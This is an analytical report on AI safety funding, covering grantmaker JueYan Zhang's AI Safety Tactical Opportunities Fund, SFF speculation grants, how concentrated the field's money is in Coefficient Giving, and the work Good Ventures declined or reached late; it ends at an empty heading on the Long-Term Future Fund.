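# JueYan Zhang and the gaps in AI safety funding

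## What Zhang has said and done about AI safety funding

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI systems. Donors fund much of the work outside the AI companies. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* lists research staff, computing time, equipment and office space as inputs that this money covers. Donors also fund training programmes and policy work. A funding gap is work that a well-informed donor would think worth funding but that no current funder pays for, or pays for in time.

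JueYan Zhang is a grantmaker in San Francisco. In September 2023 he started the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which aims to fill urgent funding gaps quickly. AISTOF is a pooled fund, in which several donors combine their money and a single manager or team chooses the grants. Donors give up their say over individual grants, but they don't need their own staff to find and vet projects, and the manager can commit money without first consulting each donor.

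### Career and writing

Zhang worked in finance before he became a grantmaker. According to *JueYan Zhang*, a short biography on the website of the science foundation Schmidt Sciences, he studied business administration and statistics at the University of California, Berkeley. He then spent a decade as a hedge fund manager "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of funders that the grants platform Manifund last updated on November 1, 2026, describes him as a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, the asset management company.

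Zhang's profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers, is under the name JueYan and lists several other roles. He chairs the investment committee of Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, sits on the board of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, and advises Schmidt Sciences on its AI safety programme. He also helped start two charities, Suvita and Family Empowerment Media, with seed money. These roles probably help him in his main job of filling funding gaps, which requires knowing what other funders have declined or not yet reached.

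Zhang appears never to have published an analysis of gaps in AI safety funding. In December 2025 his forum profile showed one post and six comments. The post, from 2023, is about how charities should handle cash and foreign currency. He advised them to keep more than one bank account, hold spare cash in a money market fund, match currency holdings to spending, and watch for hidden exchange fees. He calculated that, at the interest rates of the time, a charity with $1 million in an ordinary savings account was giving up $48,800 a year. He thought that following all of this advice would be worth about as much to a typical organisation as raising 5% more money.

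Three of the six comments are replies about banking and investment advice. The other three concern funding and come from one thread that followed the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. FTX's founder had promised enormous sums to charity. Within days of the collapse, Kahn (2022) reported on the distress among nonprofits in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant rounds funded mainly by the investor Jaan Tallinn, responded by doubling its fast-grant budgets.

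One forum user welcomed the increase. Zhang replied, in a comment preserved in *All of JueYan's Comments + Replies*, that as far as he knew SFF's main budget was not growing. He said the fund was bringing forward a larger part of its next round, which could help organisations with acute needs. He agreed that money was "shrinking quite a lot", especially for longtermist organisations, which work on the far future and risks to human survival, and for "meta" organisations, which support the effective altruism movement. He told them to plan accordingly.

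Another user asked whether individuals could apply. Zhang replied that SFF paid only charities and projects they hosted, so it would suit few individuals. Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder in the field, could pay individuals, but he thought it was "quite bandwidth-constrained at the moment", meaning short of staff time. In his third comment, he explained that SFF supported both whole organisations and specific projects.

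These were quick answers to applicants at an unusual time, and Zhang hedged the one about SFF's budget. His remark about shrinking money describes late 2022 and no longer holds. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's name since late 2025) is allocating $1 billion to catastrophic risks in 2026. His reply about individuals suggests that a good applicant could miss out even while both funders had money, if SFF could not easily pay a person without a charity behind them and Open Philanthropy could but lacked the time. Zhang did not say this himself, though some of his later grants are consistent with it.

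### How speculation grants work

Zhang's reading of SFF's announcement follows from how SFF makes grants. In its main rounds, which take months, a panel of recommenders enters how much they value each additional dollar for each applicant, and software turns those judgments into recommended grants. Speculation grants are faster because one trusted person, called a Speculator, approves them from a personal budget outside the round. SFF says approval can come as soon as a week after the request, though there is no fixed deadline. Zhang is a Speculator.

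SFF later subtracts the fast grant from the total the main round recommends and pays the charity any remainder. Suppose a Speculator has approved $50,000. If the panel then recommends $120,000, the charity receives another $70,000. If the panel recommends $30,000, the charity receives nothing more but keeps the $50,000. The fast grant therefore increases a charity's total only when the panel recommends less than the charity has already received. Otherwise, the charity gets the same total but receives some of it sooner.

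The Speculators' budgets were large relative to the funding rounds they were deducted from. SFF (2022) expected to distribute about $8 million in its second round of that year. *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, published by SFF, reports that the scheme began earlier in 2022 with about 20 volunteers sharing roughly $4 million. By about December, the combined budget had reached some $10 million, according to the forum notice *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source*. If the Speculators had spent all of it on projects the panel also liked, the deductions could have used up an entire round of about $8 million. The scheme has since grown to about 40 Speculators and $20 million.

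A second mechanism keeps the Speculators in line with the panel. After each round, SFF adjusts their budgets according to how well the recommenders rate their grants. In SFF's example, Alice starts with $200,000 and approves a $50,000 grant, which leaves her $150,000. The recommenders judge that the grant was worth $33,000, measured in units of the most valuable dollar in the round. Tallinn has set aside three times the total value of all the fast grants, measured the same way, to replenish budgets. Alice therefore gets back 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, and her new budget is $249,000. The budget measures how much SFF will act on her advice and is not her own money.

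A commenter on the forum notice pointed out that if a grant's rating cannot fall below zero, a Speculator who wants a bigger budget has reason to back a project with a small chance of great success, even if the likely harm outweighs the benefit. The Speculator gains if the project succeeds but loses nothing extra if it does damage.

Applicants seeking faster funding must still complete the full application for the main round, which the panel evaluates after the fact.

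### How AISTOF works

AISTOF has no application form. Zhang keeps track of the field and approaches people, or they approach him, according to Manifold Markets (2025), a half-written set of notes now marked as very out of date. According to the notes, AISTOF's donors each give between $100,000 and $10 million a year to charity. The fund has about one full-time employee, and its website was still a "Coming Soon" page in November 2026. It also has no formal way to donate. Manifund suggests that would-be donors contact Zhang on LinkedIn, and that applicants post a public proposal on Manifund and hope he sees it.

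Zhang decides alone, so no committee has to meet. But the fund's reach depends on whom he knows and what he happens to read, and a good applicant outside those circles has no way to apply.

On its Manifund page, *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*, the fund describes itself as "structured to be fast" and says it covers governance, technical alignment (making AI systems act as their designers intend), and evaluations and audits. It publishes no decision times, so outsiders cannot compare its speed with, for example, the six to eight weeks that the Transformative AI Fund quotes its applicants.

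*An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*, by an adviser outside the fund who has helped projects raise about $2 million in total, praised AISTOF for speed, responsiveness and initiative. It criticized the fund for concentrating on emergency bridge funding, which carries a project to its next grant, at the expense of continuing support. The review reflects one person's experience, and the reviewer disclosed that some of the funders reviewed had supported the reviewer's own friends and projects. It also describes AISTOF as a case of one rich person empowering one capable grantmaker, but the fund describes itself as a vehicle for many donors. One donor may supply most of the money, or the reviewer may have been mistaken.

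### Three grants

Zhang's account on Manifund shows two payments. One was $13,000 for a doctoral student in the United States to move to Britain for a temporary role at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the ministry that handles AI policy. The other was $3,000 towards visa fees for an American researcher taking a temporary role at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. The account is in Zhang's name rather than AISTOF's, so the money may have been his own or the fund's.

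Both payments fit the situation he had described to the individuals who asked about SFF. Neither recipient was a charity, and a slow funding decision can come after a temporary post has started. The sums were also tiny by big funders' standards. Coefficient Giving's smallest grants are around $12,000, four times the visa fee. The payments helped get researchers into government at the right moment, though it is unknown whether either person would have gone without the money.

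That gap has since narrowed. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants at scale in 2026, offers individuals up to $20,000. The application takes 15 minutes, and BlueDot decides in five days on average. It had made 1,181 of these grants by November 1, 2026, according to Manifund.

By contrast, it is hard to say what gap AISTOF's money filled in the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million for alignment research run by the UK AI Security Institute, because the other backers are so large. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. The backers have not published their individual shares. AISTOF's money may have arrived early, made the fund larger, or given Zhang's donors a place in a large government programme.

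### How large the fund is

Published figures for AISTOF's size vary, partly because they measure different things. One comes from Trace, a database of AI safety grants that Manifund launched in August 2026.

| What the figure counts | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Raised, in an older biography | More than $10 million, with more than $7 million paid out | Schmidt Sciences |
| Raised, in the fund's current description | More than $30 million, with more than 150 grants committed | AISTOF's page on Manifund |
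| Given through the Manifund platform alone | $4.6 million to 46 projects since 2024 | AISTOF's page on Manifund |
| Given in total, as an outside estimate | $47 million | Trace, in Manifund's bulletin |
| Expected giving in 2026 | $40 million | Private communications, in Manifund's bulletin |

The two fundraising figures are easy to reconcile, since the fund has grown. The $47 million estimate is harder to reconcile with them, because a fund cannot give away more than it has raised. Either AISTOF has raised well over $30 million, which the words "more than" in its public figure allow, or the estimate is too high. Trace puts giving at $15 million in 2025 and $25 million in 2026. That leaves about $7 million for the earlier years, which matches the amount paid out in the old biography. Trace's estimate for 2026 is also well below the $40 million that Manifund expects, based on private communications.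 If Manifund's figure is right, the fund's lifetime giving will pass $60 million by the end of 2026, twice the minimum it publicly says it has raised.

Trace itemises only 9% of AISTOF's $47 million, or a little over $4 million. That is close to the total AISTOF has given through Manifund, so most of the itemised grants were probably made there. Trace has 49 records for AISTOF, which reports more than 150 grants. AISTOF publishes no yearly totals or full list of grants, and Trace does not link the remaining $43 million, roughly, to particular recipients.

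This limits what anyone can infer about Zhang's views from his grants. The visible grants average about $100,000 and come mostly from a platform where people post their projects publicly. If the fund has spent the $30 million it reports, the average across all its grants is closer to $200,000, so the hidden ones are probably larger and may be of a different kind. No public record shows what he turned down, which would reveal more about his priorities than a list of what he funded.

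Even a fully documented grant shows only that Zhang thought it a good use of his donors' money at that price and on that date. He might have paid the $3,000 visa fee because he considers government testing of AI models badly underfunded, or because he knew the researcher was excellent and saw that nobody else would pay before the job began.

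## How concentrated the money is

Manifund's bulletin lists AISTOF beside twelve other funders, so readers can work out what share of the field's money each one directs. The largest is Coefficient Giving. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and directs their gifts. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit whose causes include AI misuse and cooperation between AI systems. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026, is a platform where donors choose and fund projects together. The Astralis Foundation and the GTR AI Safety Fund are European funders.

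The dollar figures below, in millions, come from Manifund. Each percentage is a funder's figure divided by the total for that year.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 1,000 | 54.0% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6% | 200 | 10.8% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3% | 100 | 5.4% |
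| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | 100 | 5.4% |
| SFF | 35 | 6.2% | 64 | 3.5% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2.4% |
| AISTOF | 15 | 2.6% | 40 | 2.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8% | 20 | 1.1% |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0% | 11 | 0.6% |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | – | 10 | 0.5% |
| Manifund | 6 | 1.1% | 8 | 0.4% |
| Transformative AI Fund (LTFF in 2025) | 1.2 | 0.2% | 4 | 0.2% |
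| Total | 566.2 | 100% | 1,852 | 100% |

Coefficient gave almost three-quarters of the money in 2025 and expects to give a little over half in 2026. AISTOF's giving more than doubles, but its share falls because the total more than triples.

According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its technical AI safety team gave $157 million in 2025. All the other funders in the table combined gave the same amount. Funding was already concentrated in 2022. A 2023 overview of the field's funding estimated that Open Philanthropy spent about $73 million on AI safety that year, roughly ten times as much as SFF.

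### How far to trust the shares

Manifund calls many of its numbers best guesses. It took Coefficient's 2025 figure from public grant lists and Astralis's forecast from a job advertisement. For BlueDot and itself, it scaled up ten months of giving to a full year.

Coefficient's 2025 figure matters most because it makes up so much of the total. Manifund added $324.3 million from Coefficient's fund for transformative AI to $85 million from its fund for global catastrophic risks, a category wider than AI. Without the second fund, Coefficient's share falls to 67%. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving counts $351 million committed in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. That would make its share 69%, so the broad finding holds under either alternative count.

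The same doubt applies to the $1 billion for catastrophic risks in 2026, but that figure is probably about right for AI alone, or a little low. In September, Coefficient Giving said it was on track to commit more than $1 billion to its AI safety portfolio, and it counted biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far that year.

Anyone measuring concentration from published grants during 2026 would have found AI safety funding much less concentrated than it was. By mid-October, the public lists for Coefficient's two funds included about $287 million in grants for 2026, less than the $352 million Coefficient says it committed in August alone. The lists did not yet include its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

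Coefficient's share for 2026 also depends on how multi-year grants are counted. Coefficient counts a grant when it commits the money, and some of its large grants cover several years. Its $68 million renewal for the research group Epoch AI covers three years, and more than $70 million for the technical lab Redwood Research covers two. The German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to the GTR fund over three to seven years, but Manifund counts only about $10 million of that for 2026. If Manifund spread Coefficient's multi-year grants in the same way, Coefficient's share for 2026 would be lower.

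Some money appears twice. Coefficient gave BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025, and BlueDot's own grants have a separate row. AISTOF gave $2.77 million through Manifund's platform in the first ten months of 2026. The LTFF put about $2 million into Lightcone's first round. Even if all of BlueDot's $11 million came from Coefficient, removing these overlaps would cut the 2026 total by about $16 million and raise Coefficient's share by only half a percentage point.

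Several rows for smaller funders overstate AI safety funding because they include other causes. SFF recommended $34.33 million in its 2025 round, of which about $29 million went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Biosecurity received about $2.5 million, and the rest went to other causes, including fertility and forecasting. Macroscopic's forecast of up to $100 million covers all its focus areas, including animal welfare.

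Omissions from Manifund's table, by contrast, make Coefficient's share look larger than it is. The table has no 2025 figure for Astralis, which raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If all of that fell in 2025, Coefficient's share would drop from 72% to 69%. The table also leaves out the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, which lists $7.08 million of grants for 2025, more than Manifund itself gave. The Trace database covers more than 800 funders, and although most are probably small, the table's thirteen rows cannot represent them all.

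Manifund also leaves out the chipmaker Nvidia, which in October 2026 promised British AI safety research $250 million worth of computing power over five years. This would come to $50 million a year, more than AISTOF expects to give, but researchers couldn't use it to pay rent or hire colleagues. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* that researchers would get access through Nvidia's own cloud partners and that the parties had yet to agree anything.

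The forecasts are the weakest part of the table. In March 2026 Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, but six months later that giving was heading for nearly three times the 2025 level. In the July edition of its bulletin, Manifund doubled Longview's first-half growth, which implied about $350 million for 2026. In the November edition it used $200 million, a figure from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. With the July figure, Coefficient's share would be 50%. It is safe to say that Coefficient gave most of the money in 2025, but less certain that it will give more than half in 2026.

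### Counting donors instead of funders

A list of organisations can make the field look more varied than it is, because one donor can give through several of them. The clearest case is the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which ran its 2025 round for one donor, Jaan Tallinn, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. When the 2026 round opened, SFF again named only Tallinn and expected to distribute $20–40 million across all its rounds that year.

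Dustin Moskovitz then joined SFF as a second donor. The main round alone recommended $63.13 million, of which $34.10 million came from Tallinn and $29.03 million from Moskovitz. Tallinn's share was almost the same as the $34.33 million recommended on his behalf the year before, so the whole increase came from Moskovitz. SFF grew by more than 80% as an organisation because the field's largest donor sent some of his money by another route.

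The planned funding for Lightcone Commons was similarly concentrated. Habryka (2026) announced the platform in *Lightcone Commons* with a tentative list of donors for the first round. Tallinn would give $10 million if others matched it, and Moskovitz about $5 million. Two anonymous donors would add at least $5 million together, and the LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which some of the LTFF's former managers run, about $2 million each. Tallinn and Moskovitz would have supplied about $15 million of a little over $24 million. The round has since grown to about $45 million, and Lightcone no longer publishes what each large donor gave, so Tallinn's and Moskovitz's final shares could be higher or lower.

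Lightcone's way of splitting costs helps explain what a second donor adds. Donors rate projects much as SFF's recommenders do, and two donors who want to fund the same project share its cost in proportion to their total budgets. If one has $10 million to give, the other has $5 million, and both want a project to have $100,000, the first pays about $67,000 and the second about $33,000. If the second donor thinks the project deserves $150,000, that donor pays the last $50,000 alone. The second donor's money therefore frees some of the first donor's budget for lower-rated projects where the two agree, and it can also support work that the first donor would never have paid for.

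Moskovitz's total is hard to determine because Coefficient Giving also directs other people's money. It reports directing more than $1 billion across all causes in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It doesn't say how much of that went to AI. If Good Ventures supplies all of Coefficient's AI money in 2026, adding about $34 million through SFF and Lightcone brings the couple's share of the table to 56%. If it supplies four-fifths, as it did across all causes in 2025, their share is about 45%.

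A new donor who gives through Coefficient or Longview enters the field without adding a funder to the list. Small donors often do this, though they barely affect the totals. Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. Those donors gave about $690 each on average, and together about 0.3% of the year's giving. Longview is now closing the fund.

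Funders that share a donor may still use different evaluators. SFF used twelve part-time recommenders in 2026, and they assessed applications independently of Coefficient's staff. A project that Coefficient had turned down could therefore be reconsidered at SFF, even though some of the money came from the same donor. But the pool of evaluators is also small. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz evaluates grants for both SFF and Lightcone. Caleb Parikh ran the LTFF, manages the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, advises the Transformative AI Fund and evaluates grants for Lightcone. An applicant who approached all of these funders might deal with the same person several times.

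Some of the money expected in 2026 seems to come from funders other than Coefficient. The OpenAI Foundation, Astralis and GTR together account for $360 million of the forecast, or 19%. Without them, Coefficient's share would be 67%, not far below its 2025 level, so most of the apparent fall in concentration depends on these three.

The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million makes up most of that $360 million and is among the least certain figures. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, a programme that also covers biological and cyber threats and the effects of AI on young people. By November 1 it had not published a list of recipients. If it gave only $130 million, Coefficient's share would rise to 58%. The foundation's money is independent of Moskovitz and Tallinn, but its wealth is tied to OpenAI, whose products safety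 researchers study.

Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. It says it has well over a dozen donors in several countries, none of them dominant. By August 2026 it had raised more than $60 million that year, and it planned to reach about $100 million by the end of the year, mainly for work in Europe and Asia. GTR is much smaller, and its money comes from Beckers, though it invites other donors to join. Manifund notes that Astralis quotes Beckers on its homepage, so the two funders may not be entirely separate. Even so, Astralis and GTR weaken Manifund's remark in the July edition of its bulletin that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. That edition covered neither of them.

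### Concentration and unfunded projects

These shares don't show whether a good project went without money. Every worthwhile project could be funded even if one funder supplied nearly all the money, and ten funders of equal size could all reject the same good proposal for the same reason. Concentration makes gaps more likely, since a project that the main funder declines has fewer other possible funders, but finding a gap requires evidence about particular projects.

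Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists grants that SFF's recommenders supported beyond what Tallinn had paid for, so that other donors could fund them. The next year's recommenders had more money, but one of them, Mowshowitz, wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that he would have been happy to see his choices receive vastly more than the round had to give. He wrote this before SFF announced the results. The main round then came to more than twice the top of SFF's $14–28 million estimate, which may have met part of the need he saw.

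The most direct figures come from grantmaking.ai, a small project housed at Manifund, which gave away $1 million in a round that closed in July 2026. Reviewers endorsed 91 of the 581 applications, but only 33 projects received money, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. An endorsement is a weaker judgement than a decision to fund, and some of those projects may have found money elsewhere. Lightcone imported recent applications from grantmaking.ai into its own first round, but by November 1 it had not published which projects it funded.

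## What the largest funder avoids or reached late

A good project can go without Coefficient Giving's money for three reasons. Good Ventures, which supplies most of that money, may not want to fund that type of work. Coefficient's staff may recognise the project's value too late. Or the project may be better off without the money, because a link to Coefficient would damage its reputation or independence.

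### Work that Good Ventures declines

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes", which it did not name. They made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. Good Ventures had expanded quickly and stretched its leaders too thin, so it wanted to narrow its work to strategies they believed in and had time for. Good Ventures made the decision, not the Open Philanthropy staff who recommended its grants. It accepted that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities and hoped other donors would take on some of them.

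Benjamin Todd, in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, supplied some of the missing detail that December. He had just served as a recommender in SFF's 2024 round. He named four categories that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding, and noted that the categories were his own:

- Many Republican-leaning think tanks, such as the Foundation for American Innovation.
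- "Post-alignment" causes, meaning problems that would remain even if AI systems did what their designers intended. His examples were digital sentience (whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally) and the regulation of explosive growth.
- The rationality community, a network of people interested in better reasoning and, often, in AI risk. It includes the discussion site LessWrong, its operator Lightcone, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and two training organisations, SPARC and the Center for Applied Rationality.
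- Outreach to high school students, such as the programme Non-Trivial.

Todd also listed work that Good Ventures was not funding, or not funding fully, for other reasons. Foundations cannot contribute to political campaigns. Open Philanthropy had judged that most work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, fell below its funding bar. It had left nuclear security out of its official causes because AI work looked more cost-effective on average.

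He guessed that many of the affected organisations could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He estimated that to be funded in SFF's round, they had to promise 1.5 to 3 times as much benefit per dollar as other applicants.

Other donors could still find it hard to replace a cut of less than 10%. Coefficient Giving says it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024. A tenth of that is almost $17 million, and replacing it would have taken most of SFF's 2024 round, which came to a little over $19 million. The real cut may have been much smaller.

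Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the announcement misdescribed the change. According to Habryka, Good Ventures had ruled out groups because of their ideas and associations, so Lightcone could not get money even for its work on AI risk. A funder that had only left a cause could still have paid for that work. He said several Open Philanthropy staff had confirmed to him that working in an excluded area usually made an organisation ineligible altogether.

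Moskovitz replied that he could not know every grantee and had first tried narrower cuts without success, so he had needed to make broad cuts. He rejected the common reading that he was worried only about publicity. Controversial grants, he said, also took up his energy, attention and political influence, which were scarcer than money. He wanted other donors to support the excluded work.

Habryka had a stake in the dispute because his organisation had lost funding, but Moskovitz's reply supports Habryka's main point. Good Ventures had cut off some organisations regardless of what they were working on, and the term "sub-causes" does not convey that. Habryka did not accuse anyone of lying.

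They also disagreed about conservative groups. Habryka claimed that Open Philanthropy would fund no policy work even slightly right of centre, because of Moskovitz's politics. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker who worked on AI policy answered that Good Ventures had ruled out only some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy, and that staff regularly recommended such work to other donors. Those donors had millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions, but staff had found few proposals good enough. Habryka thought Open Philanthropy did not know most of the people who could do the work. If the grantmaker was right, there was little or no funding gap here, because other donors were ready to pay for what Good Ventures refused.

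Good Ventures has since reopened some of these areas. On October 1, 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures would support work on the moral status of digital minds and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case. The update did not mention the rationality community or high school outreach.

Other money has gone to these areas too. Longview reported in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* that it supported US policy advocacy and digital sentience in 2025. Moskovitz's own donations through Lightcone Commons may also have gone to groups that Good Ventures stopped funding, but the platform has not published a list of its grants.

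### Technical research that Open Philanthropy reached late

Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) that this spending was too slow and that the organisation was now catching up. One reason was that a search for a senior outsider with technical safety experience had failed. The other was that Open Philanthropy had been disappointed by earlier technical grants and had not revised that view quickly enough as AI improved. With more capable models, researchers can test predictions about dangerous behaviour directly and then try out countermeasures, so a grant could now buy more useful research.

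Berger thought Open Philanthropy had probably also been slow on information security, which includes protecting AI models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) from theft. It had recognised early that this mattered, but in recent years nobody there had been clearly responsible for it.

Less than three months before Berger's review, Todd had noticed part of the problem from outside Open Philanthropy. He wrote that the organization was probably underfunding technical safety nonprofits, partly because it had struggled to hire.

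That October, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) repeated the admission in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). It added that it was glad AISTOF had independently funded some technical work before Open Philanthropy scaled up its own funding. This is probably the best public evidence that Zhang filled a gap, because it comes from the funder that had left it open.

It is still limited evidence, because Open Philanthropy did not name any AISTOF grants or describe their results. Open Philanthropy was also trying to recruit donors and offered to introduce them to AISTOF. AISTOF could have filled only a small part of the gap. By the end of 2024, it had given away roughly $7 million across all types of work, about a seventh of what Open Philanthropy committed to technical research in 2024 alone.

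Open Philanthropy's technical team roughly tripled its giving in 2025. Coefficient Giving says it more than doubled its wider commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding that year, to $351 million.

Coefficient has also sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million for him to set up an AI safety institute. Tsimerman holds a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, so a less famous applicant may wait longer.

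In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind* to find founders for new organisations. The project combines a public call with talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder. Coefficient also published a list of initiatives it wants to fund. According to Manifund, funding starts at $200,000 to $2 million for the earliest stage and can exceed $200 million for the largest projects. Someone who needs $50,000 to test an idea would fall below the lowest band. Five days before the launch, Coefficient had handed over its career development grants to BlueDot.

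The 2024 delay happened because Open Philanthropy had undervalued a type of research, and faster approvals would not have corrected that misjudgement. Coefficient Giving could be undervaluing another type now. It also says that staff time is still the main limit on its work, and that it expects to keep turning down good proposals so that it can concentrate on its most important bets.

### Groups that Good Ventures' money could harm

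Even when Good Ventures was eager to fund a policy group, accepting the grant could make some officials less likely to trust the group's advice. Moskovitz is a major donor to the Democratic Party, so a conservative group that relied on his money might find it harder to get a hearing from Republicans. A European group funded mostly by Americans may seem to speak for American interests. Coefficient Giving argues that such groups benefit from funders who are identifiably right of centre or European. In late 2024 Todd thought that probably more than 20 think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear influenced by an American organisation.

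Good Ventures is now open to funding conservative groups, but they may still find its money awkward to accept.

Financial interests can cause similar trouble, since a funder that owned shares in AI companies might profit from the policies its grantees recommended. According to Manifund, Coefficient said in October 2026 that when it or Good Ventures invests in an AI or biosecurity company, the shares normally go to the Against Malaria Foundation, so neither stands to profit. This removes one possible conflict of interest but doesn't help a group that needs a European or conservative backer.

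Many of Coefficient's top grantees also want no single funder to supply more than a minority of their money. Under such a cap, an outside donation can raise a grantee's budget by more than the amount donated. Suppose a think tank will take no more than half its budget from Good Ventures and has raised $600,000 elsewhere. Good Ventures can give at most $600,000, for a total of $1.2 million, even if it would like to give more. If a new donor adds $100,000, Good Ventures can also add $100,000, and the budget rises to $1.4 million.

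Under a stricter cap, each outside dollar releases less money from Good Ventures. If Good Ventures may supply at most a third of the budget, that amount is 50 cents. In general, for a maximum share of c, it is c/(1 − c) dollars. Open Philanthropy estimated that the typical amount was about one dollar, and it sometimes offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find other donors.

The think tank gets the extra money only if the cap limits its funding. If it needed just $1.2 million, Good Ventures would probably cut its own grant by $100,000 once the new donor gave. Even when an outside dollar does release another from Good Ventures, that second dollar would otherwise have gone to a different project, so the gain from it is only the difference between what the two projects achieve.

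### Whether outside grants are two to five times as cost-effective

Open Philanthropy told donors twice in the October essay that it could typically recommend grants it believed were 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. Marginal funding goes to the last grants Good Ventures considers worth making, so the comparison is with its least cost-effective grants, not its average ones. The claim covers only grants that Open Philanthropy recommends, and donors choosing on their own might do worse. Open Philanthropy gave no calculation for the range and did not identify the grants behind it.

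A cap could produce the range only if a think tank achieved more per dollar than Good Ventures' marginal grant. If the think tank achieves 1.5 times as much, and each outside dollar allows Good Ventures to give one more, the outside dollar achieves 1.5. The Good Ventures dollar adds 0.5, because it achieves 1.5 instead of the 1 it would have achieved elsewhere. The total is 2. A total of 5 would require a think tank that achieves 3 times as much as the marginal grant, so that the outside dollar achieves 3 and the Good Ventures dollar adds 2. If the think tank were only as good as the marginal grant, the outside dollar would achieve 1 and the match would add nothing. Open Philanthropy did not say whether it reasoned this way.

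A grant for work that Good Ventures refuses to fund doesn't free up money for anything else, so the whole multiple has to come from the work itself. Todd's estimate that the funding bar is 1.5 to 3 times higher gives some outside support for the lower half of the range, but it is one recommender's impression of one round and predates the partial reopening.

Open Philanthropy also pointed to a general shortage of money. It estimated climate philanthropy at about $9–15 billion in 2023, roughly 20 times its figure for AI safety in 2024. That shortage cannot explain the multiple by itself, because it also makes Good Ventures' marginal grants more valuable.

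Open Philanthropy had a reason to make outside giving look attractive, because it was asking donors who could give at least $250,000 a year to use its advice. But the claim also implies that its main funder was leaving better opportunities unfunded, which Good Ventures had already conceded in 2024. The policy grantmaker who answered Habryka said that the other donors Open Philanthropy advised declined most of its recommendations. Those donors may have disagreed with its estimates or had restrictions of their own. Even so, in 2025 Coefficient Giving more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures.

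The multiple may also have changed since the essay. Good Ventures has probably moved on to less valuable grants as its giving has grown, which would raise the multiple. But other funders have also grown and may have taken some of the best outside opportunities, which would lower it. Given the refusals and caps, a well-advised donor can plausibly beat Good Ventures' marginal grant, perhaps by a factor of two. The only support for a factor of five is Open Philanthropy's own statement.

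## What smaller donors can add, and the objections

Todd's December 2024 article also argued that smaller donors could do more than fund what Good Ventures refused to. Open Philanthropy was large and short of staff, he argued, so it could easily miss new organisations that needed less than $250,000, individuals seeking grants, and urgent requests. A smaller donor could back such a project first, as an angel investor backs a start-up, and then pass it on to Open Philanthropy for the funding to expand. He expected the most pressing gaps to be better covered within a couple of years, which was a reason to give early.

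Commenters on the article hardly tested this argument. One reader said it had persuaded them to sell an extra $200,000 of OpenAI shares to donate quickly. Most of the others suggested places to give, and some promoted their own organisations. Austin Chen recommended Manifund's regranting programme, which gives chosen individuals a budget for early-stage projects. Another commenter preferred the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), especially for donors less optimistic about policy work.

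An early donor's impact depends on what would have happened without the donation. If Open Philanthropy would have found the project a year later, the donor has paid for one extra year of work, but if the founder would have given up and taken another job, the donor can claim credit for much more. According to Manifund, the incubator Halcyon Futures reports 30 new organisations and companies launched and $500 million raised in follow-on funding. Larger backers clearly take up projects that someone else funded first, but Halcyon's totals don't show how many of these projects would have started without its support.

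### The decline of the LTFF

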